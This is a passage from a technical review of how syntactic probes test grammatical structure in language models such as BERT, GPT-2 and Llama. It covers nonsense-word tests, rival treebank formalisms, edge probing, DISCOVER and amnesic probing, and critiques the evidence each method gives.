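The loss is zero when the correct tree is a minimum spanning tree, so the parser can reach zero loss without getting every distance right. For example, a parser that put linked words 1 apart and all other pairs 10 apart would recover every tree perfectly without distinguishing words two links apart from words ten links apart.

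Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained the structural probe and the parser on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser found more correct links in seven of them, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation with tree distance in all nine. When the researchers recomputed the distances by counting links in each predicted tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

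Changing the loss function moved the English score by twice the 5.5-point gap between ELMo and BERT-large in Hewitt and Manning's table, although the treebanks differ. Since the network and the number of parameters stayed the same, the difference came only from the tool. Probe scores can therefore be compared across networks only when the loss and the measure are the same.

One of the paper's reviewers objected that the parser's training requires trees, so the parser can no longer show whether the network itself contains them. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into tables of distances. They are right about the source of the trees, but the two losses still test different claims. Hewitt and Manning chose a strict hypothesis, that the distances between all pairs of words match the tree, and a parser could do well on a network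 that fails that test. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer to measure the share of correct links, because that measure is established and nobody had argued for the other measure. The share of correct links suits the question of how much of the tree a simple tool can extract, but it is weaker evidence for a claim about geometry.

### Nonsense words with real grammar

When Lewis Carroll writes in *Jabberwocky* that "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe", readers can tell that *toves* is a plural noun and *gyre* a verb without knowing what either means. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, built a test set on this principle. They added regular endings such as plural *-s* to a list of one-syllable pseudowords that look like plausible English, which gave them 1,361 word types. They then replaced words in the test sentences of an English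 Universal Dependencies treebank with pseudowords of the same grammatical form. For example, *Janet will back the bill* might become *Janet will snerf the plome*, which has the same dependency tree.

They trained the structural probe and the perceptron version on ordinary sentences, using the large BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, then tested both probes on the original and the nonsense sentences. Two baselines, the chain and the majority tree, ignore the words and therefore score the same on both sets. The majority tree links the positions that are most often linked in training sentences of the same length.

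Every network did worse on nonsense. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three networks. BERT still led by 20.4 points over a baseline that combined static word vectors with positions. The structural probe, which they scored by correlation, had less of a lead to lose:

| Network | Lead over the majority tree, ordinary sentences | Lead over the majority tree, nonsense sentences |
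|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

Since the majority tree's score doesn't change, these figures mean the correlation fell by 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. GPT-2 dropped to 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584. The small leads on ordinary sentences matter as much as the falls, because a tree based only on sentence length came within 0.078 of BERT.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, and that studies using them shouldn't be cited as evidence about grammar alone. They don't conclude that BERT lacks grammar. The probes were trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning is a useful cue, and might have learned to do without it if trained on nonsense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough pseudowords to test this.

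### What else nonsense words take away

Some of the fall in performance on nonsense would occur even if a probe extracted grammar perfectly, because the grammatical form of a sentence doesn't always determine its tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore ask too much when they argue that a probe which really extracted grammar would do equally well on nonsense. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) distinguish the structure of a sentence from the devices that signal it, such as word order, function words and endings. In *the dog chased the cat from the room*, those devices leave open whether *from the room* describes the chasing or the cat, and readers choose the more likely meaning. Pseudowords preserve the devices but remove the meaning that readers use to choose. If *plome* replaces the last word of *I drink coffee with milk*, nobody can tell whether *with plome* describes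 the coffee or the drinking.

Words also carry grammatical information that their endings don't show. For example, *give* can take two objects, while *sleep* normally takes none. Replacing a verb with a pseudoword removes this information along with the verb's meaning.

Nonsense words are also unfamiliar input. A network that has never met *snerf* may process the whole sentence poorly, including parts it would otherwise analyse correctly. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) uses nonsense-word sentences to check whether neurons that seemed selective for hierarchical grammar were really selective for familiar language. Some components, but not the majority, were selective for both. A fall in a probe's score on such sentences is therefore not enough to show whether the cause is missing meaning or unfamiliarity.

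The way software splits words makes this worse. Tokenizers break unfamiliar words into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the activation of the first piece. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation for the first piece of a pseudoword can't contain anything about the rest of the word, including an ending that marks it as a plural or a verb. BERT processes text in both directions, so its activation for the first piece can include this information. This difference may partly explain why GPT-2 came last, though the experiment doesn't test this.

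### Real words in implausible sentences

An alternative is to write nonsense with real words, as in Chomsky's *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) introduced this method for testing language models, replacing words at random with others of the same part of speech and form. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, chose real words to avoid tokens the network had never seen in training. One experiment generated sentences such as *She traded her the epicenter* and measured how close the verb's activation was to the average activation of each of *gave*, *made*, *put* and *took*. In RoBERTa, the verb was closest to *gave* in sentences of this pattern, and verbs in the three other patterns tested were also closer to the word expected for their pattern. Because the verbs were random, the sentence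 pattern must have caused the difference.

Random replacement can easily produce bad grammar, for instance by giving *sleep* an object. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces a content word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. Further rules fix details, so that *an apple* becomes *a bicycle* and not *an bicycle*. Annotators judged 78% of the resulting English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for the 2018 method. The figures were 73% and 10% in German, and 87% and 0% in French, though the French sample had only 30 sentences.

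Arps and colleagues tested a probe for labelled dependency trees on such sentences in five languages. Its scores fell, but it kept most of its performance even though the sentences no longer had a sensible meaning. Scores fell more for a network that reads from left to right than for one that reads in both directions, and more for finding the right head than for naming the relation. Arps and colleagues take the results as evidence that the probe learns grammar independently of meaning, though "partly independently" would be safer, since the scores did fall. The substitutes in these sentences were familiar words with suitable grammar. It isn't clear that a probe keeps most of its performance with pseudowords, so unfamiliarity and missing grammatical information probably account for some of the fall in scores there.

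*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), an earlier study by the same first author, made nonsense versions of the training sentences as well as the test sentences by replacing a third or two thirds of the words. This addresses the concern about probes trained only on sensible text. But the study also replaced function words and had no rules specific to English, so more of its sentences were likely to be ungrammatical.

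### Controlled sentences

Changing the words can show that a probe uses meaning, but not whether it relies on word position, because every word keeps its place. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 sentences in which they could vary position and structure separately. They trained the structural probe and an extension of it, the polar probe, on ordinary English sentences. The polar probe also predicts the direction and type of each link. The activations came from the 16th layer of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They then measured how often the probes linked a subject to its verb.

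One set of sentences separated the subject from its verb with adverbs, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. This barely changes the structure, but a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

A second set of sentences placed another noun next to the verb, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*. With even one such phrase, the probes tended to link *moves* to both *mouse* and *cat*, and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. Because a spanning tree cannot contain loops, linking *moves* to both nouns also rules out the correct link between *mouse* and *cat*. The polar probe made more errors when both nouns were singular or both plural, which suggests that it relies partly on matching the forms of nouns and verbs. Ungrammatical verb forms also increased the errors.

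These results show that the probe is less robust than a few good early examples from one network had made it look. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* showed trees for four sentences with a growing number of nouns between subject and verb. In all four, the probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together. According to the post, the trees also contained errors no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that BERT was less prone to the error with *cat* than the left-to-right models.

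On ordinary sentences, the probe was also less accurate on links deep in the tree, and at a depth of ten it did no better than distances between raw activations, computed without the learned $B$. But distance had the stronger effect when the deeper links were shorter. In *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*, the probes found the deepest link, between *fox* and *protects*, more reliably than the shallower, longer ones. Raw activations did as well as the probes on that link, presumably because the two words are adjacent.

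On ordinary text, the probes were almost equally accurate for links between expected words and links between surprising ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer from this that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. This fits the results for real-word nonsense. It doesn't contradict the results for pseudowords, because the network had a chance to learn the grammar of even the surprising words in web text.

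Despite these failures, the probes recovered links in ordinary text far more accurately than either raw activations or a baseline that links nearby words, so a preference for neighbouring words can't fully explain their success. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards short links. The network may also store the tree in a form that no linear map can recover, or the network itself may have got the structure wrong. Testing the probe's output against the treebank can't distinguish between these causes, and it is a different test from comparing that output with the network's own behaviour.

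### Random trees for real sentences

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) ran the opposite experiment in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*. They kept the sentences but replaced the parse trees with randomly generated ones, then trained probes on BERT-large to reproduce the random trees. A random tree has nothing to do with its sentence, so a probe can match it only by memorising. They therefore scored the probes for random trees on the training sentences, where memorising helps, and the probes for real trees on new sentences.

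They compared the structural probe with a modified version. Any matrix $B$ can be written as $UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ rotate the space and $D$ stretches it along separate axes. The rotation $U$ comes last and doesn't change distances, so it drops out:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \sum_k d_k^2\,\big(v_k^\top(h_i-h_j)\big)^2.$$

Here $v_k$ is the $k$-th axis and $d_k$ is its weight. The orthogonal probe learns the axes and weights directly, with a penalty that keeps the axes perpendicular. It can in principle represent the same distances as the original probe, but most of the weights shrink to zero in training, which leaves it with less capacity to memorise.

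| Correlation with | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the parse tree | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Distance in a random tree | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Depth in the parse tree | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| Depth in a random tree | 0.206 | 0.136 |

Both probes fit real trees far better than random ones, even though the comparison favours the random trees. A score of 0.242 is little memorisation for a matrix with about a million entries. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that part of it comes from properties common to all trees, for example that two words each one link away from a third must be two links apart. The orthogonal probe memorises slightly less and is almost as accurate. It also used more axes for the random trees than for the real ones (399 compared with 189 for distance), as expected if the random trees had no pattern to exploit.

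Hewitt and Liang's control task tests whether a probe memorises individual words, but a new random tree for each sentence tests only whether it memorises whole sentences. This control would not detect a probe that had learned to link neighbouring words, because a random tree is no more likely to link neighbours than other pairs. Limisiewicz and Mareček's results show that position is easy to recover, since a probe for the distance between words' positions reached 0.979. In a jointly trained probe, 23 of the 126 axes for distance in the parse tree also measured distance in the sentence. The structural probe's lead is 0.60 over random trees and about 0.26 over a chain linking each word to the next, which scored 0.584 in Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's tests on the same treebank.

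## Different linguistic theories fitted to the same activations

Scoring a probe against a single treebank can't show whether a rival analysis of the same sentences would have fitted the network just as well. Researchers can test this by keeping the network and the type of probe fixed and changing the linguistic theory used to annotate the sentences.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared Universal Dependencies (UD) with a variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). UD links nouns and verbs directly to each other where it can, because those links tend to look alike across languages. SUD gives more prominence to function words, such as auxiliaries and prepositions. The difference shows in part of *The dog has chased the cat from the room*:

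| Word | Head in UD | Depth in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has | chased | 1 | (root) | 0 |
| chased | (root) | 0 | has | 1 |
| from | room | 2 | chased | 2 |
| the | room | 2 | room | 4 |
| room | chased | 1 | from | 3 |

UD treats *from* as a marker on *room*, much like a case ending, whereas SUD treats *room* as the object of *from*. The SUD tree is also taller, with four links from the root to the deepest word instead of two.

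### Thirteen languages, two kinds of tree

Kulmizev and colleagues fitted the structural probe to multilingual BERT and to an ELMo model for each of 13 languages, using UD treebanks and versions of them converted to SUD. The probe makes distances between activations match distances in a tree. To identify heads, they also used the depth probe and treated the shallower word in each link as the head. They scored the results by the percentage of words given the correct head.

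UD fitted better on average. In BERT its lead appeared at layer 3, reached 3 points at layer 7, and was 4 points when the probe could use a weighted average of all the layers. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest barely changed this lead. Preferences varied widely between languages, and the table covers the nine whose preferences the paper describes most clearly. Adpositions are prepositions, which come before the noun, and their equivalents that come after it.

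| Language | Adpositions (% of words) | Average height in UD | Average height in SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by 10 points or more in the best layers |
| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by 10 points or more in the best layers |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 | 7.30 | UD |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 | 3.37 | Neither clearly |
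| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 | 4.22 | Neither clearly |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 | 4.07 | Neither clearly |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

The structural probe fits UD better than SUD in languages where SUD trees are much taller. Across the 13 languages, the correlation between the extra height and UD's lead was 0.82. Even Chinese, which has few adpositions, fits this pattern, because its SUD trees are more than two links taller. If the probe performs worse on tall trees, any theory that draws flatter ones has an advantage, whatever its merits as a theory of language. UD's lead in most languages would then not show that BERT analyses them in the UD style.

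The evidence is mixed on whether the probe itself favors UD. A conventional parser, which retrains BERT's weights, scored 89.9% on UD and 89.6% on SUD, so SUD trees aren't harder to predict in general. They are harder only when the tree has to be read from distances and depths in an unmodified network, which is consistent with a limitation of the probe. But a preference built into the probe should also have appeared in BERT's lowest layers, and UD had no lead there. The probe was less accurate in those layers, though, so a preference would have been harder to detect.

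Height may not be the full explanation. In both formalisms, the parse has to show which word *from the room* describes. SUD links that word to *from*, while UD links it to *room*. The probe was much less accurate on prepositions in SUD, but it had no matching loss of accuracy on nouns in UD. The same ambiguity therefore reduced accuracy less when the correct link joined two content words.

### Edge probing and the classical pipeline

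Researchers can also test theories about the order in which a network analyses a sentence. Older language software worked as a pipeline that tagged words, parsed the sentence, and then handled tasks involving meaning, such as identifying who did what and which expressions refer to the same person. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing, which puts these tasks into a common format. The probe predicts a label from the activations for one or two spans of text. For example, it might label the span *Barack Obama* as "person", or predict whether *Barack Obama* and *he* refer to the same person.

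*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) applied edge probing to eight tasks. BERT's weights stayed fixed, and each probe learned how much to draw on each layer,

$$h = \sum_\ell s_\ell h_\ell,$$

where the weights $s_\ell$ add up to one. The average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell s_\ell$, is the task's centre of gravity. A probe that drew equally on layers 4 and 8 would have its centre at 6. As Li summarises the result, probes for meaning gave more weight to the upper layers than probes for grammar did.

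The tasks came from linguists' existing list, so the method could not reveal a step that isn't on it. The order of the tasks is a real finding because it could have come out differently, but it has other possible explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed that the later tasks need words from further away, which are easiest to recover from higher layers. The learned weights are also an indirect guide to location, because if two layers carry the same information, the probe can put its weight on either.

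Kulmizev and colleagues later recovered trees best from layers 7 and 8, compared with layers 5 and 6 in the pipeline paper, though they used a different BERT and a different probe. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) repeated the pipeline experiment on Dutch. For each layer, it trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a weighted sum of that layer and the ones below it. Even for part-of-speech tagging, the useful information was spread over different layers, so it is hard to assign a task to one step of a pipeline.

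### Test items the probe has seen before

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge probing datasets and found that many test items repeat items from the training data. They removed the items that a probe could answer from memory, then compared BERT with a random-network baseline. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probe. The figures for the full test sets are calculated from the percentage falls they report.

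| Task | Items answerable from memory | BERT / random, full test set | BERT / random, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 96.8 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 24.8 |
| Named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 86.9% | 96.8 / 82.8 | 88.0 / 54.3 |
| Type of dependency link (Penn Treebank) | 62.2% | 86.6 / 52.6 | 78.6 / 33.6 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 68.9 / 66.3 | 64.5 / 63.1 |
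| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 56.2 / 22.6 | 55.1 / 22.4 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the removed items as those that appear in training with only one label. That can't be right for parts of speech, because more than half the tokens in Wall Street Journal text belong to ambiguous word types. The 97.1% figure makes more sense if it includes every item that appears in training with the correct label at least once.

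If so, the filter leaves only unfamiliar words and familiar words in unfamiliar uses. A probe that only looks words up will fail on these, so the random network's fall to 24.8% is largely a result of the test's design. BERT's 83.3% is more informative because looking words up can't produce it.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that biased test sets largely explain why trained and random networks often scored alike. They count four of seven datasets in Voita and Titov's experiments on which the trained network had no clear lead. But BERT was already 31 points ahead on parts of speech before filtering, so the choice of random network must matter too. And on the task of deciding whether two words are linked, filtering reduced BERT's lead over the random network from 2.6 points to 1.3.

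Repetition may have contributed to the pipeline result. In OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, the share of items answerable from memory is 98% for part-of-speech tags, 71% for named entities, 45% for phrases, 37% for coreference and 32% for semantic roles. It is 7% or less in the datasets for finer semantic properties and for relations between nouns. The shares fall in roughly the order of the pipeline, from grammar to meaning. Word identity is easiest to read in the early layers, so probes for tasks early in the pipeline might favour those layers regardless of what BERT does there. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's experiment can't settle this because they probed only the top layer.

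### A prediction from phase theory

A network might also represent distinctions that a treebank's labels leave out. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on UD trees and used them to test a prediction from a different theory, Chomsky's minimalist syntax.

In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its outer edge. A finite clause (one with a tensed verb, such as *he ate*) is a phase, and so is a smaller unit inside it, built around the verb. Chen and Chin add the assumption that a network will represent two words as closer together if the same completed phase contains both.

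They generated 1,000 sets of three questions and measured the distance between the embedded subject (*him* or *he*) and its verb (*eat* or *ate*) in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. By their count, UD puts one link between the two words in all three questions, so they reasoned that any difference in distance must come from something other than the probe's training labels. The last column shows the median change from the first question, given as a range across the models.

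| Question | Links, by Chen and Chin's count | Links, by UD's guidelines | Words apart | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did she let him eat? | 1 | 2 | 1 | (baseline) |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | 2 | 2 | +0.08 to +0.31 |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 to −0.29 |

In all 13 models, the subject and verb were further apart than in the baseline in the infinitival clause (*him to eat*) and closer together in the finite one, each at a majority of layers. Chen and Chin explain that a phase boundary separates the two words in both clauses and pushes them apart, while in the finite clause another phase encloses both words and pulls them together. The distance falls below the baseline only if the pull is stronger than the push, which phase theory doesn't predict.

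A more serious problem is that the training labels probably contain the contrast already. The Universal Dependencies (UD) guideline for the relation *xcomp* gives the example *We expect them to change their minds*. Both *them* and *change* attach to *expect*, so they are two links apart, whereas *he* and *ate* are one link apart. A probe that had learned UD perfectly would therefore place the subject and verb closer together in the finite clause, which is what Chen and Chin found.

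The construction isn't rare in the probe's training data, the English Web Treebank. In *iobj/obj (with ccomp and xcomp) consistency in matrix verb annotations*, a thread on the treebank's issue tracker, tzshi (2018) counted 903 cases in which a verb has both an object and an *xcomp*. A reply mentions *make* and *let* among the verbs, both of which Chen and Chin used in their baseline questions. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* for another English corpus, GUM, shows the same analysis without *to* in an example ending in *it go*, where both words attach to the verb before them. If the baseline questions with *see* and *watch* follow the same pattern, the labels also predict a finite distance below the baseline.

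The labels don't explain the increase in the infinitival clause, where they predict no change from the baseline. Word distance could explain it, because *to* stands between the two words there, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes make more errors when other words separate a subject from its verb. UD labels and word distance together could therefore produce both parts of the result. They don't easily explain why the changes are so small, since the labels differ by a whole link, but phase theory doesn't predict a size either.

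Chen and Chin checked the distances, but they used an automatic parser, spaCy, instead of the treebank's annotation. The parser usually treated *him* as the subject of *eat*. Chen and Chin acknowledge in a footnote that attaching the pronoun to the main verb would increase the distance, but they rely on the parser's output as evidence that the distance is constant.

Their other controls don't rule out UD's labels as the explanation. One used *expect* with both clause types, as in *What did she expect he ate?*, and the finite distance was again smaller than the infinitival one in all 13 models. But UD's labels differ between these clauses too, and in four models the finite distance was no longer below the baseline. In another experiment, they replaced the main verb's activation with one from a different question, such as *think* for *expect*. Since the words stayed the same, *to* can't explain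 the resulting changes. But a verb's identity is also a good predictor of how UD will attach the next pronoun, so the labels could still explain them.

Chen and Chin have better evidence from a second pair of words, *what* and the embedded subject. Under the guidelines, these words are two links apart in *What did she think he ate?* and three apart in *What did she expect him to eat?* The labels predict a smaller distance in the finite question, but the measured distance was larger in all 13 models. Phase theory predicts this result because *what* crosses more phase boundaries there. The probe would also produce it by making a simple parsing error. If it attached *what* to the nearer verb, *he* would be three links away and *him* only two.

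One way to settle this would be to relabel the treebank so that *him* and *eat* are one link apart, then retrain the probes. If the contrast between finite and infinitival clauses remained, the original labels could not be its source.

### Binding words to roles

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use a method called DISCOVER, which works in the opposite direction from a probe by predicting a network's activations from a symbolic description of the input. They then replace the real activations with the predicted ones and test whether the network still gives the right answer.

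The predictions use a formula that Smolensky introduced in 1987, the tensor product representation. Suppose the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8). Adding them gives (2.6, 1.5) for both *dogs jump* and *jump dogs*, so the order is lost. A tensor product representation first binds each word to a vector for its role, multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the role "first word" is (1, 0) and "second word" is (0, 1), *dogs jump* becomes

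$$\begin{pmatrix}2.0\\-0.3\end{pmatrix}\otimes(1,0)+\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\1.8\end{pmatrix}\otimes(0,1)=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.6\\-0.3&1.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Jump dogs* has the same columns in reverse order, so the two are now distinct. In general, DISCOVER predicts an activation as

$$\hat h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a word or other symbol and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. Training finds the vectors, the matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ that bring the predictions closest to the real activations. The researcher chooses the roles.

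One scheme, called bag-of-words, gives every word the same role. With the role (1, 1), both orders of *dogs* and *jump* produce a matrix with two identical columns, (2.6, 1.5). The rest of the method stays the same, so this scheme serves as a null hypothesis. If it predicted the activations well enough for the network to keep working, we would not need to suppose that the network represents how the words are arranged.

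McCoy and colleagues first tried this on small networks that manipulate lists of letters. For one type of network that reverses lists, roles based on a letter's position from both ends preserved at least 99.98% of the correct answers in every run, while bag-of-words, the null hypothesis, did poorly. Bag-of-words did well when the networks had to sort letters alphabetically, which made the original order irrelevant, so the method could support the null hypothesis when it was correct. Extra parameters don't explain the position scheme's success, because a scheme based on neighbouring letters did worse with 729 roles than the position scheme did with 21.

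They then applied DISCOVER to the activation for the full stop after a sentence in seven large language models. They tested the predicted activations with a separate network trained to reconstruct the sentence from that activation. Word positions worked much better than syntactic roles taken from a dependency parse, but this test favours positions because a reconstruction counts as correct only if every word is in the right place. On tasks such as turning active sentences into passive ones, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, generated the answer itself from the predicted activations, and roles such as "adjective modifying the object" worked best. Which theory fits better can therefore depend on what the activations are used for.

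DISCOVER can also add structure of its own. The separate network reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from the real activations in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from DISCOVER's predictions. McCoy and colleagues infer that GPT-OSS represents the symbolic structure imperfectly and that DISCOVER gives a cleaner version. They may be right, but DISCOVER computes its predictions from the correct words and positions, which the researchers supply. The extra 25 points came from the tool, so the 96% does not measure what GPT-OSS encodes.

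A harder test leaves certain combinations, such as the letter C in third position, out of DISCOVER's training and checks whether it can predict them. It can do so only if the network combines symbols and roles in a regular way. DISCOVER failed this test on artificial networks built without such regularity, as it should. It beat the chance baseline on nearly all the trained networks, though the exceptions included GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

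### How much each comparison can establish

A comparison of theories ranks only the theories it includes. Kulmizev and colleagues compared two tree formalisms and no structureless alternative, and their parsing algorithm always returned a tree, so the result would have been a tree whatever the activations encoded. The comparison would also be more convincing if they had run it on networks with random weights, to see whether flatter trees fit better there too.

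A prediction that the training labels don't contain would be stronger evidence, because the probe couldn't have learned it from the annotators. But it is hard to establish that the labels don't contain it, because that requires checking how the treebank annotates the construction. DISCOVER's bag-of-words scheme lets the result count against structure altogether, as it did on sorting, where the scheme succeeded. Rejecting the bag-of-words scheme shows that arrangement matters, but not which theory of arrangement is right, since a scheme with more detailed roles can imitate a simpler one.

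## Tests of whether the network uses what the probe finds

A theory of grammar can fit a network's activations closely even if the network's output doesn't depend on the structure the theory describes. A property is encoded if a probe can predict it from the activations, and used if the output depends on it. Most of the evidence so far concerns encoding.

### Properties that could not help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode properties that don't help with their training task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense was useless for the task. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs)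 and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they drew random samples of the same sizes from the full collection.

The networks turned each sentence into a single vector, either by adding up its word vectors or by running an LSTM over it in both directions. A probe with 200 hidden units then predicted the property from that vector. Where verbs or nouns determined the label, the probe's training and test sentences had none of them in common, so memorising words wouldn't help. Each cell in the table gives the probe's accuracy, first for the network whose training data varied in the property, then for the network whose data didn't.

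| Sentence vector | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| LSTM, largest values | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last activation | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by less than a percentage point on average, and raised it slightly in two of the 12 comparisons.

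Much of the information came from the word vectors, which the networks took from GloVe, a ready-made set trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on the full collection starting from random word vectors, probing accuracy on tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. A probe on a network that uses ready-made vectors therefore measures the results of two training tasks. Even so, the researchers found that networks with word vectors trained from scratch encoded properties their task didn't require, and that networks trained on artificial data encoded a property that was pure noise.

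The property wasn't perfectly constant. The automatic rules that sorted the sentences matched the probing benchmark's labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so they must have let some exceptions through, and the tense filter applied only to main verbs. But a few exceptions seem unlikely to explain scores this close.

The experiment shows only that a network can encode a property it doesn't need. The network might still respond to tense when given a present-tense sentence, even though doing so never helped it in training.

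### Removing the directions a probe relies on

Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and measured how much worse the network became at predicting words. For a probe that reads a single direction $w$ of length 1, the removal is

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

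Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The probe's output is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), for which the output is zero. The output also becomes zero for every other activation once the direction, multiplied by the probe's output for that activation, is subtracted from it.

After one removal, a new probe can usually still find the property in the remaining directions, so the researchers train another probe, remove its directions too, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than guessing. With 45 tags, each round can remove up to 45 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations. Removing that much would damage the predictions whatever the directions encoded, so the study also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

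Removing information about part of speech from BERT harmed its word predictions much more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries made almost no difference, although probes could find it. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the predictions depended on the property.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), a philosophical analysis of what such experiments establish, identifies a problem with each kind of result. If removal has no effect, the network may still use the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. Earlier work had shown that a nonlinear probe can recover a property after this kind of removal. If removal has an effect, the cause may be the loss of something else. In the example above, a second property might depend only on the first entry of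 the activation, which has dropped from 2 to 0.8. Removal would then change the output even if the network used only that second property.

Harding illustrates the difficulty with *The man with the children [MASK] at us*, where BERT should give *waves* a higher probability than *wave*. Suppose a researcher removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, and BERT no longer does so. This could be because BERT uses number to choose the verb, but it could also be because the removal disrupted BERT's analysis of the sentence, so that it no longer links the verb to *man*.

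The random comparison only partly answers this objection. It shows how much damage to expect from removing a given number of directions, but a random direction probably carries less useful information of any kind than one a probe has picked out. Part of speech is closely tied to word identity and meaning, so removing it could easily remove some information about those too. A closer comparison would remove directions that carry as much information about a different property.

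### Do models with better probe scores know more grammar?

Researchers often use probe scores to compare models, assuming that a model whose activations yield better trees knows grammar better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

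They trained three probes for each model: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and one that picks each word's head. Before training, they subtracted each word's initial vector from its activation to reduce the influence of word meaning. They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models to predict BLiMP accuracy from the accuracy of the probe's trees on the acceptable sentences. A slope of 0.1 means a model whose probe scores ten points higher tends to score one point higher on BLiMP.

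| Test | Structural probe: slope (*p*) | Orthogonal probe: slope (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.127 (0.157) |
| Reflexives: *Many girls insulted themselves / herself* | 0.165 (0.019) | 0.173 (0.002) |
| Verb agreement: *These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla* | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.119 (1.0) |
| Filler and gap: *Brett knew what / that many waiters find* | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.100 (1.0) |

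After correction for testing 13 individual phenomena, only reflexives reached significance. For the head-picking probe, the slope across the whole benchmark was zero.

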